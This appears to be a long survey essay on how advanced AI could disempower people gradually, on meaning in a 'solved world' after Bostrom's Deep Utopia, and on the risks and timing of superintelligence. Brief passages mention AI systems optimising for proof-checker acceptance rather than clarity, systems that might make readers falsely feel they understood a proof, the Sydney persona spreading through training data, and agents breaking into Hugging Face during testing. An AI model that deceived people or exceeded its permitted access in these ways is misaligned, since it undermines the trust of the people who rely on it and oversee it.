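People have so far kept some influence over the economy, culture and the state, partly because these systems depend on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could end that dependence, and that people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to take it.

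Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit influence. People exercise explicit influence when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They have implicit influence because they are needed, both as the soldiers a coup depends on and in ordinary roles. Even a dictator has to keep most of his taxpayers and clerks fed and reasonably willing to cooperate. The researchers think people underestimate implicit influence because they have never seen a society without it.

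In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP is paid to workers, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would stop being people's main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A firm that insisted on human supervision would lose business to faster rivals. Students would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make human workers even less useful.

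Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which machines take over every task within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, probably because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable until too many people compete for the little that remains. The model isn't evidence about what will happen, but it does show why good wages in the early years of AI wouldn't prove that workers were safe.

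People could become richer and still lose most of their influence. Suppose households now account for 70 of every 100 dollars of spending, and companies and other institutions account for the other 30. If household spending grew by 3 percent a year and institutional spending, increasingly directed by AI, grew by 20 percent, then after twenty years households would spend 126 dollars and institutions would spend 1,150. Households would be spending 80 percent more, but their share of the total would have fallen from 70 percent to about 10 percent.

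Cheap films and medicines would still improve people's lives, but the supply of land hardly grows. In this example, whose numbers are invented, households would end up with a tenth of the land instead of seven tenths if every buyer spent the same fraction of their money on it. The paper calls the fall in people's share "relative disempowerment". This could lead to what it calls "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet even basic needs in a rich economy.

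### Would governments still listen?

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would depend on AI companies for its revenue and perhaps on AI systems to do the work of police and officials. They compare such governments to "rentier states", which fund themselves from oil and tend to listen less to their citizens.

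*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to help anyone. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the two Gulf monarchies. Their citizens mostly live well but have little say in government, which makes these countries a better warning about the kind of future Kulveit and his colleagues describe. The proposed tax could also make a state more like a rentier state by making it rely on AI for revenue.

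Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Pensioners are also hard for the argument to explain. They no longer work or serve in the army, yet democratic governments treat them generously because they vote. But pensioners live among working relatives, and human officials count their votes and pay their pensions. Nobody has tried democracy in a country where almost no one works or serves in the army and machines do the officials' jobs.

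### Culture without human hosts

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas spread from person to person, so an idea that ruins the people who hold it usually dies out with them. A cult that forbids its members to have children, for example, survives only by finding converts. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea might survive without any healthy human followers.

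Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example that did little harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily fall into the same role.

They also compare the possible future of human culture to the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures now produce remarkable work and reach wide audiences, but the cultures have little influence on the countries around them.

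*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of influence would start in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The best experimental evidence is less clear. During the 2020 US election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. Over three months, these users spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes hardly changed. That doesn't rule out slower effects, or effects on a whole society at once.

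### Would people notice and resist?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster with almost no opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse, he says, whereas real societies also produce movements, laws and conflicts that push the other way. People respond to what they think a technology means, so the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major upheaval before it arrives.

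This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default, but it offers limited comfort. The upheavals Jedlička has in mind could be violent, and resistance works best while people are still needed. When the Luddites broke machines in England in the 1810s, the government sent thousands of soldiers to stop them. Later generations of factory workers won shorter hours and the vote, partly because employers and armies couldn't do without them. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right, people who want to resist have good reason to do it early.

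*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can depend on something without being ruled by it. City dwellers, for example, depend completely on the people who run the sewers but aren't governed by them. By the paper's definition, people have permanently lost their power only if they have no meaningful influence and no realistic way to regain it. That makes it important to keep alternatives working, such as human officials who could still run an office if a city switched off its AI system.

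*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that trouble could start before machines replace anyone, because people will first compete with others who use AI assistants. If the assistants make their users faster but also shift the values expressed in their work, those users will win, and more of a society's work will drift away from what people care about.

### Mathematicians and proofs nobody has read

Mathematicians recently faced all of these changes at once. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said it had proved that a smoothly flowing fluid, under smooth forces, can reach a point where its speed becomes infinite. This would solve the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that some ten thousand AI agents produced 166 pages of argument and 616,000 lines of computer-checked Lean code, and that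 as of 20 September nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof. By then one outsider had reported rebuilding the code and auditing its axioms, but had not checked every part of the result.

Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a reader why something is true, from a certificate, which only establishes that it is. He quotes his colleague Hugo Duminil-Copin, who compared this to the difference between climbing Everest and being dropped on the summit from the air.

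Computers have helped with proofs for fifty years. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised a strategy themselves for proving that four colours are enough for any flat map, then used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. In August 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI in work closely related to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Buckmaster could still explain the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. In OpenAI's proof, a machine put the strategy together, although people could presumably still read it. Gamburd expects that machines will soon produce proofs too long and tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime.

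His reason is a simple case of a machine goal. Training rewards a system when the proof checker, Lean, accepts its proof, whether or not a human could follow the argument. Mathematics suits this kind of training very well, because proofs can be checked without a human judge and almost all of the subject is available as text. Nobody has told the systems to make mathematics unintelligible, but they optimise for the correctness that Lean measures and get no reward for clarity.

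Gamburd thinks the decisive moment comes when mathematicians publish, reward and build on such a result although none of them understands it. They would be accepting it on authority, as medieval believers accepted truths that the clergy passed on in Latin. He sees a small first sign of this in the Clay Institute's statement of 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". In the same statement, however, the institute called its process "deliberately unhurried", so it had not given up its own judgement.

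Mathematicians already rely on many results they haven't checked. Gamburd answers that this trust is like a promissory note, since anyone with the training could in principle read the proof. The difference may be smaller than he suggests. The original proof classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, fills well over ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors. Very few people have understood the whole of it, and some of them wrote a new version partly because they feared the knowledge would die with them. Every known proof of the four-colour theorem also relies on a computer, and this hasn't stopped mathematicians from continuing their work.

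People still enjoy playing chess, although machines beat them easily. Gamburd replies that people always played chess for pleasure, whereas mathematics showed that human beings could know something for certain without taking anyone's word for it. This difference matters most to people who do mathematics for that kind of certainty. An engineer who wants to know whether a formula is safe to use may be content with a certificate that it is correct.

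The machines could also learn to explain their proofs. Timothy Gowers, another leading mathematician, thinks the proofs are badly written rather than unreadable, and a company could reward its system for proofs that readers find clear. But human readers are slow and expensive, while an automated checker costs almost nothing. A system trained on readers' ratings might also get better at making people feel they understood a proof even if they didn't.

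Gamburd wants mathematicians to accept something as mathematics only once a person understands it and can explain it to someone else. He thinks AI companies need mathematicians' approval badly enough for this to work, at least while several companies compete, and he advises mathematicians to cooperate only with companies that respect their practices. Mathematicians would have this influence only as long as companies cared about their approval. An aircraft maker, for example, could use a certified result about airflow even if journals rejected it.

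The affair could also make mathematicians more secretive. Buckmaster believes OpenAI's agents drew on the same line of research that he and Alpöge were following, though Alpöge has said the proof looks closer to a different one. Gamburd worries that people who fear losing their ideas to a machine will keep early work secret, as mathematicians did in the sixteenth century. That would weaken a community that reasons in public, even if every proof were correct.

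### Could AI help people judge together?

AI can also help people argue and decide. In *Rethinking AI in the age of climate collapse*, Vega (2026) warns that officials who treat climate change as an optimisation problem may hide political questions, such as who should bear the costs. But Vega also says communities have used early-warning systems, open data and pollution maps to take more part in such decisions. Residents who can measure the smoke from a factory have evidence to show the council. Vega doesn't test how often this changes a decision.

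Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a more direct test in the journal *Science* in 2024. They built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on divisive political questions, and the system drafted a statement it predicted the whole group would endorse. The members criticised the draft and the system revised it. On average, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

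The Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts statements for a group to endorse, might not fit Habermas's own idea of deliberation. Participants wrote to the machine and never had to persuade each other. Its goal was endorsement, which people can give to a vague statement as well as to a wise one. Still, the researchers found that the statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of repeating the majority's view. People who would otherwise never have discussed the question also had to consider what others thought about it.

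A tool like this seems most useful when people can question and refuse what it produces. The care agency could likewise buy software that lets the widow and her carer agree on a time, then replans the route around it. Today's technology could easily do this, but the council would have to ask for it and accept fewer visits an hour.

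## What people might lose if control succeeded

Suppose the council does ask for that software, and everything else goes equally well: the machines are safe, and people share power fairly and have near-total control over nature. The widow's carer could then stay all afternoon to hear about the garden, but nobody would need her to. A machine could wash the widow, remember the name of every rose and perhaps be better company than the carer. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about a world like this. He introduces the book by asking what a greyhound would do with the mechanical lure if it ever caught it.

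### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom uses the term "shallow redundancy" for the loss of paid work once machines do every job better and more cheaply. The writer Calum Chace mentions a possible exception, jobs that customers want a conscious being to do, but machines would take those too if they became conscious. Bostrom considers this problem relatively superficial. His remedy, as Hammerton explains, is a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy art, sport, nature, food and conversation.

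So far people have been slow to choose leisure. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer and hardly need to work. Bostrom guesses that people now work roughly 25 percent less. They have mostly used their extra wealth to buy more things, often to keep up with the neighbours.

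Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic connection between work and meaning. Some evidence supports a connection. After the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read. The men also walked more slowly. But the villagers were poor, and they hadn't chosen to stop working. Many pensioners with enough money stay busy and cheerful, so poverty and lost status may explain much of what happened in Marienthal.

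"Deep redundancy" goes further, because leisure loses much of its point too. If nanobots kept people fit and an AI could edit their brains, they would no longer need to go running or study Italian. Parents might not be needed to bring up children either. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes Bostrom's example of an AI nanny that is more responsive than any parent and "flawed in all the right ways". Even if parents raised their children themselves, Chace adds, it would fill only a small part of a very long life.

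In what Bostrom calls the post-instrumental condition, nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. He compares the need to pay the rent or brush one's teeth to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He asks whether people would become contented blobs without such needs.

The woman who runs might keep running if she likes the cold air and the effort, because the nanobots take away only one of her reasons. Deep redundancy does the most damage to activities that people value largely because they help, and parenting is a much more worrying example than jogging.

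### What Bostrom offers instead

Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want such a world. He then lists what else it could contain, starting with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander instead imagines walking through the woods at sunrise while feeling the joy of a parent at the birth of a first child. Bostrom suggests that such pleasures need not wear out, and that someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

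Next, Bostrom adds what he calls experience texture. People could take pleasure in understanding a truth or admiring beauty, with minds much better at both than ours. This matters because pleasure alone allows some very odd lives. Chace recounts Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to be thrilled by carving chair legs. Peer has made hundreds of thousands of them without ever getting bored, even though his life is extremely boring.

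Artificial purpose gives people something to do. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole with a club, so a machine that dropped it in for her would be no help. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that every game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and that people in a utopia would spend their lives playing games.

Some purposes would be less artificial because they would come from other people. If a man wants his sister to speak at his wedding, she can't satisfy him by sending a machine with a better speech. A family also wouldn't be keeping up its traditions if it built robots to perform them. Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these to stars, which are there all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down.

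Alexander finds one version of this gimmicky, in which a man arranges to be sad unless his friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a real reason to climb. A wedding speech by the groom's sister is a much better example, because it already works. The couple could hire a professional writer today, but they want the speech to come from her, and no technology could change who she is to them.

But this kind of purpose lasts only as long as people want things from each other. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, mentioned a friend who still preferred to discuss her problems with him rather than with an AI, though she couldn't say the same of all her friends. Bostrom admits that many people find the idea of AI companions repellent, but wonders whether they have a good reason or just didn't grow up with such companions.

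### Does a meaningful life have to make a difference?

Whether Peer's life has meaning depends on which theory of meaning is right. *Meaning in Life*, by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, contrasts two kinds of theory that don't rely on God. In subjective theories, a life has meaning if the person living it gets what they want or achieves what they set out to do, so Peer's life easily qualifies. In objective theories, some ways of living are meaningful regardless of how anyone feels about them, and Peer's probably isn't one of them.

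According to Hammerton, Metz's objective theory of meaning in life requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. A nurse who saves lives meets that requirement today. In a post-instrumental world she couldn't, however hard she worked or however much she cared, because her patients would do just as well without her.

Bostrom accepts that life in deep utopia would lack this ingredient. He replies that the nurse could still be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good around her, and would have better opportunities for this than she has now. He asks why that isn't enough. He proposes his own theory of meaning as "encompassing transcendental purpose". Chace, who credits this idea to Metz, explains that such a purpose absorbs much of a person's time and energy and serves something beyond their everyday life. It doesn't have to make the world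 better.

The example of a nun who spends her life in contemplation seems to support Bostrom. Many people would call her life meaningful even if her prayers changed nothing, although she might be less content if she believed they changed nothing. Bostrom's reply also avoids the objection that loving justice without doing anything for it is a rather poor sort of love, because that objection applies only where there is injustice to fight.

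Metz could still say that someone born after smallpox was wiped out has missed something, because however virtuous she is, she can't achieve what the doctors who wiped it out did. But nobody would bring smallpox back to give her the chance. So even people who agree with Metz about what makes a life meaningful may decide that other things matter more.

Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't explain how to make that decision. Bostrom suggests that enormous pleasure and beauty might compensate for a lack of meaning, but doesn't say how to weigh one against the other. The method can change which life comes out better. As a toy example, suppose an ordinary life today scores 5 for pleasure and 5 for meaning, while a life in deep utopia scores 20 for pleasure and 1 for meaning. If the value of a life is the sum of the two, the utopian life scores higher, 21 to 10. If it is the product,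 because each is worth little without the other, today's life scores higher, 25 to 20.

Comparisons with deep utopia may also overrate life today. Alexander points out that most people aren't transforming society or pursuing a great mission. They are just getting by, and they could do that in deep utopia too, with constant bliss added. A fair comparison would consider a shop assistant who worries about her rent, and she may have less to lose than a nurse or a philosopher.

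### Sport and worship under full knowledge

Alexander doubts that even Bostrom's games and rituals would survive. In weightlifting, for example, if scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell every lifter exactly how much she could lift in a year. The few people with the best genes would compete on how closely they followed the perfect programme, and a lifter who missed a session to attend her mother's funeral would lose the gold medal to one who hadn't. If athletes could buy robot bodies, the richest would win. Team games would hold up better, since chance events such as a gust of wind could still decide a match.

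Knowing the result in advance would spoil weightlifting as something to watch. It would do less harm to the people who take part. Most runners in a big marathon already know they won't win, and many can predict their time to within a few minutes, but they still have to run the race. People who want uncertainty could also choose games with dice or hidden cards.

He argues that superintelligent people might find out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, believers would lose their rituals. If one is, he thinks going to church would be like doing one's taxes, a routine duty to a power that punishes people who neglect it. He also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs, or atone if they could edit out their own sinfulness.

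Faith and mystery might well disappear, but worship might not. Christians have traditionally held that the saints in heaven see God directly and no longer need faith, yet still worship him. People also pray to give thanks as well as to ask for help. Atonement would still matter too, since a woman who deleted her tendency to lie would still owe an apology to the friend she had lied to. A family that lights a candle for a grandmother every winter because she asked them to could continue even if every religious question were settled.

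### Would there still be something to strive for?

In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel argues that the world Bostrom worries about won't exist. Evolution requires only that some things reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits that help them do it. An AI system that can copy itself and keep its descendants much like itself starts a lineage. If that lineage's copies outnumber its deaths, it grows exponentially, and even beings with no interest in reproducing will have to compete with it for resources.

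Expanding into space wouldn't provide enough room. At a constant speed, the volume within reach grows with the cube of time, so it would grow a thousandfold between the thousandth and the ten-thousandth year. A population that doubled every century would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>27</sup> over the same period. Schwitzgebel doesn't assume that the competition would be violent, since evolution can also reward cooperation or even good taste. But he thinks a future without competition would be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage would be enough to restart it. He concludes that people would not be like spoiled children with nothing difficult to do.

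A strong enough agreement to limit copying could prevent this, though it might require the kind of permanent control that makes value lock-in frightening. A world can also contain struggle without a person's own efforts mattering. If a superintelligence tried to take a woman's land, another superintelligence would have to defend it for her. Bostrom similarly argues that even if people always want more money, they may not be able to get it by working. If Schwitzgebel is right, machines would have plenty to strive for, but people would have much less unless they became as capable as the machines.

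On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the inhabitants of such a future would share Bostrom's values. He thinks Bostrom is really asking what would satisfy academics in rich Western societies. People in other times and places have cared more about honour, conquest, or having as many descendants as there are stars. There would be no conquest in a world where people share power fairly. Honour might survive surprisingly well, because it depends on what others think of a person, not on whether they need her.

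### Gifts and snowfall

Some critics think we would lose something even before we ran out of useful work, because certain good things depend on our not being in control.

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), a book about genetic enhancement, Michael Sandel objects to the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. He thinks parents learn an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William May, because they don't choose what their children will be like. For example, a father who wanted a footballer but has a daughter who loves beetles may learn to care about beetles, which he would have missed if he had chosen to have a footballer.

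Sandel also expects more control to bring more blame. Once parents can test for a condition during pregnancy, other people may blame them if their child is born with it. He fears that solidarity would weaken too. Successful people who see their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards with less lucky people, but they might feel they owed nothing if they had chosen those talents. His fear about solidarity could turn out to be wrong, especially if everybody had the same choices.

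The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa widened the argument to modern life in general in *The Uncontrollability of the World* (2018). He distinguishes four ways people make the world controllable, by making things visible, reachable, manageable and useful. For instance, surveyors map a mountain lake, then builders put in a road, engineers regulate the water level, and a company sells the water.

Rosa thinks this effort gets in the way of what he calls resonance, in which something touches a person, she responds to it, and the encounter changes her. She can't make this happen on command. She might buy a ticket for her favourite symphony and sit through it feeling nothing. Rosa's opening example is the first snow of winter, which nobody can bring about or make last. Resorts can make snow with cannons, but people don't run to the window to look at it. He doesn't want a world entirely beyond control,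 either. He thinks people need things that are within their reach but not at their command. A skier in the path of an avalanche, for example, isn't experiencing resonance.

Children's delight in snow seems to depend on their not having chosen it themselves, but someone else may still control it. A birthday present can delight a child even though her parents planned every detail. If a town's weather office secretly chose the day of the first snowfall, the children would still run to the window.

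Carlsmith's *On green* partly explains why near-total control over nature might not satisfy everyone. He observes that people don't always want more control, and that many of their deepest pleasures involve meeting something other than themselves. Dancers respond to a partner, surfers respond to a wave, and lovers love someone who can surprise them and look back at them. "What is love if you can design your lover?" Carlsmith asks. He also feels that casually cutting down an ancient redwood is disrespectful, though he can't say exactly what he respects in it and admits that the feeling might not survive reflection.

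In *On attunement*, Carlsmith also worries that people might lose attunement, a receptive state in which the world seems full of meaning. He retells an essay by the novelist Zadie Smith, who hated Joni Mitchell's music for years. Then, on a visit to the ruins of Tintern Abbey, she found herself humming, and afterwards the songs moved her to tears, though she had learned no new fact about them. Carlsmith says that experiences like this have shaped what he cares about more than argument or strong desire has. If he is right, people who could no longer have them would lose one of the ways they discover what is worth wanting, and would use all their control to pursue what they already wanted.

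Software that gave Smith only what she asked for would never have played her Joni Mitchell again. A more capable system might have predicted her change of heart and chosen the right song for the drive to the abbey. If that worked, it is hard to say what would be wrong with it. But a person surrounded by such systems would seldom encounter anything that existed for reasons unrelated to her.

### Cancer is beyond our control too

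The obvious reply is that tumours are unbidden too. The philosopher Frances Kamm made this argument against Sandel, asking whether people should also honour cancer cells and tornadoes as parts of nature. A child who dies at four has had no time to learn from the unexpected, and her parents would have given up pleasures such as an unexpected snowfall to save her.

None of the three critics denies this. Sandel supports medicine because healing a sick child lets her natural abilities flourish. The distinction between healing and overriding nature is clear for a broken leg but very unclear for ageing, where the damage is itself natural. People need some other way to decide which of nature's gifts to refuse, and the most plausible one is to ask what each does to the people who receive it. The value of the unbidden then becomes one consideration among others, which can count against choosing a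 child's hobbies but can hardly outweigh saving her life.

Carlsmith worried that his own praise of letting go might sound too pretty. In the last essay of the series, he insists that bad things can be simply bad, without also being sacred or profound. He says that while writing, he remembered what an indifferent universe means and lost his taste for what he had just written. He also discusses Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*, in which Prior Walter, who is dying of AIDS, reaches heaven. The angels try to persuade him that death would be a mercy, but he asks them for "more life".

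In *On green*, Carlsmith says he is generally sceptical of arguments that utopia wouldn't be far better than the present. He guesses that much of utopia's value lies in radical changes that his "green" instincts resist. He also thinks that a real loss can be worth accepting.

Advocates' second reply is that people with great power could choose not to use all of it. Carlsmith likes the example of Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*. Other wizards use magic to keep off the rain, but Ogion lets it fall. A mature civilisation could cure every cancer and leave the weather alone. It could keep gardens, where people plant and weed but don't decide the shape of every leaf.

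Sandel's point about blame means it would be hard to leave parts of nature alone once people could control them. Today, nobody is at fault if rain ruins a wedding. If the town could stop the rain and chose not to, the couple would have someone to complain to, the next couple would ask for an exception, and somebody would have to keep defending the policy of leaving the rain alone.

### Can a limit work if people can remove it?

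Bostrom's artificial purposes and Ogion's restraint both rely on limits that people could lift whenever they liked. For many activities, this clearly doesn't matter. Alexander mentions that climbers don't feel cheated by the fact that a helicopter could take them up Everest. Snowdon, in Wales, is an easier example, since only one pilot has ever landed on Everest's summit. A train has carried tourists up Snowdon since 1896, and hundreds of thousands of people a year still walk. Similarly, a poet writing a sonnet could add a fifteenth line at any time, but the fourteen-line rule still helps her because she wants to write a sonnet.

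People seem to grow fonder of what they choose when they can't change their minds. In an experiment that the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert published in 2002, photography students made two prints and had to give one away. Some could swap prints over the next few days and others couldn't. Those who couldn't ended up liking their print more, though people didn't expect the chance to swap to matter. This was a small study about photographs, but if the result holds for larger things, someone who could redesign her home, her body or her character every morning might never grow fond of any of them, without realizing that the freedom to change them was the reason.

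People can sometimes bind themselves, as problem gamblers do when they ask casinos to bar them. Bostrom briefly suggests zones in which utopia is suspended, so that a climber who fell would really die. Alexander likes this idea best of everything in the book, but he sees a difficulty. The climber might lie in a crevasse and shout that she has changed her mind. If rescuers always come, she was never in much danger. If they refuse, they are letting a terrified woman die when they could save her without effort. On a mountain today, rescuers try to save everyone who calls, and the danger remains because they may not arrive in time. In a world with near-total control, the danger would remain only if someone were cruel enough to refuse a rescue.

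People might solve this problem by forgetting that they chose their limits. Alexander imagines a bored inhabitant of utopia who lives for a century as Napoleon in a simulation, with no memory of having chosen it. The limits would then feel completely real, but so would the pain, and he couldn't ask to leave. If the simulated soldiers were conscious, they would also suffer and die to make his life interesting, without having agreed to it.

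Being needed is the hardest thing to replace. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits himself feared that some people in his utopia would find life hardly worth living once they learned that their carpentry was only a game. A family that would otherwise be cold needs the carpenter who builds their house. If a machine could build it instead, he may enjoy the work as much and the family may love the house, but they wouldn't need him to keep warm.

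Other people's wishes would still limit what a person could have, without anyone deliberately creating that limit. A woman could order snow for Christmas, but she would have to ask her brother to forgive her, and he might refuse. But nothing in Bostrom's utopia would stop her from asking for a companion who resembled him and forgave her at once.

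## Whether the hope justifies the risk, and how fast to go

Many people would give up being needed in return for an end to cancer. It is harder to say whether they should also accept some chance that everybody dies. Bostrom has worked on this question for more than twenty years, and his answer depends mostly on whose lives count. People should be patient about developing AI if everyone who might ever live counts, but waiting is much harder to justify if only people now alive count, because about 170,000 of them die every day.

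### How many lives are at stake

In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom estimated that at least 10<sup>16</sup> more people could live on Earth over time. He assumed that the planet stays habitable for another billion years, that it can support a billion people at a time, and that each person lives for about a century.

His larger estimate is 10<sup>52</sup> lives. It assumes that our descendants settle much of the reachable universe and that most future minds run on computers, with 10<sup>54</sup> years of experience between them. It also assumes that software can have experiences.

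Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) shows how such numbers are calculated. It considers only our local supercluster of galaxies, which has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If computers around each star could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second, and simulating a brain took 10<sup>17</sup>, the supercluster could run 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once. With ten billion biological people around each star instead, it would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people. Replacing bodies with software multiplies the total by 10<sup>15</sup>, so most of the biggest estimate depends on the untested claim that a computer could run a mind.

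Bostrom thinks the exact figures hardly matter because they are all huge. Even with 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives on average.

### Four kinds of existential catastrophe

Bostrom used numbers like these to derive a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He defines four kinds of existential catastrophe: humanity goes extinct before reaching technological maturity, stagnates permanently without reaching it, reaches it in a flawed way, or reaches it but is later ruined.

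Flawed realisation is the class of risk that should worry transhumanists most, because it could happen even if they achieve the control over nature they hope for. For example, machines that aren't conscious could gain almost complete control over nature and replace people. Civilisation would then be mature, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. A dictator could also lock in his own values for a million years. Under maxipok, reaching maximal control makes neither outcome any better.

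Counting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe is more contentious. If people kept today's technology and lived in peace for a billion years, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> mostly good lives, but Bostrom's definition would still call this an existential catastrophe because the other 10<sup>52</sup> possible lives would never exist. That sounds absurd to anyone who thinks that people who never exist don't miss anything. The definition also means that a follower of maxipok can't support a permanent ban on superintelligence if technological maturity requires superintelligence, though she could support a very long delay.

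### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom concludes that people who want as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, even though he estimates that each second's delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for about 10<sup>29</sup> lives. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last one billion years and be equally good throughout, starting it ten million years late would lose only 1 percent of it. So it would be worth waiting ten million years to cut the risk of losing everything by one percentage point, and one year to cut it by a ten-millionth of a point.

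This calculation gives unborn people the same weight as living ones and doesn't discount the future. It also assumes that waiting brings no other dangers. If nuclear war or an engineered plague could end civilisation in the meantime, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than it increased these other risks to be worthwhile.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance safety against the risk that those people die of old age first. He worked through that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). There he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

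In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance of failure x, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

That figure depends on treating the 1,300th year of life as worth as much as the coming year. Bostrom's medium case uses a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes a year of life worth 3 percent less for each year a person has to wait for it. At that rate, if the yearly risk of death is constant before and after the launch, the limit falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. The model also compares only launching now with never launching, although people could launch later.

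A simple case shows when waiting pays. About 0.75 percent of people die each year. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence arrives now, and q the chance if it arrives in a year. The average person survives with probability 1 − p in the first case and 0.9925 × (1 − q) in the second, since she first has to live through the year. Waiting is better for her if

p − q > 0.0075 × (1 − q).

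When the risk of catastrophe is small, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. When the risk is 50 percent, a cut of about 0.4 points is enough, because the people who die during the year would have had a 50 percent chance of dying in the catastrophe anyway.

The rule makes a lot of assumptions:

- Only people alive today count, and they count equally whatever their age.
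- Success ends all deaths at once, and failure kills everybody at once.
- Nobody discounts the future, and the quality of life doesn't matter.
- The death rate stays the same during the wait, and no other disaster happens.
- Somebody can choose the date.

The assumption that success ends all deaths especially favors moving fast. If success only halved the death rate, the cut in risk needed to justify a delay would also be roughly half as large.

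Suppose the risk today is 20 percent and researchers can reduce it by a fifth each year. The first year of waiting cuts it by 4 points, which is well worth the delay. The eighth year cuts it by 0.84 points and the ninth would cut it by only 0.67, so people should launch after eight years, when the risk is 3.4 percent. About 91 percent of those now alive could then expect to survive, compared with 80 percent if the launch happened at once. Somebody who counts all future people would wait about 79 years. The smallest yearly cut that justifies waiting is several million times smaller for that person, but the wait is only about ten times longer, because a risk that shrinks by a fifth every year soon becomes tiny.

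Research seldom progresses that steadily, and Bostrom lets its speed vary in his fuller models. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the first fully capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests developing it quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch in his models, because waiting then improves safety so little.

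The plan assumes that a finished system is fairly safe while people study it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. The plan would also require a company to stop just when its product had become most valuable.

People also differ in how long they should want to wait. By the simple rule, a healthy 20-year-old with a yearly risk of death of 0.07 percent should wait a year for any cut in the risk from AI larger than 0.07 percentage points. An 85-year-old man, whose yearly risk of death is roughly 10 percent, would want a cut of nearly 10 points. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose. He adds that concern for each other may lead grandparents to favour waiting and grandchildren to favour hurrying.

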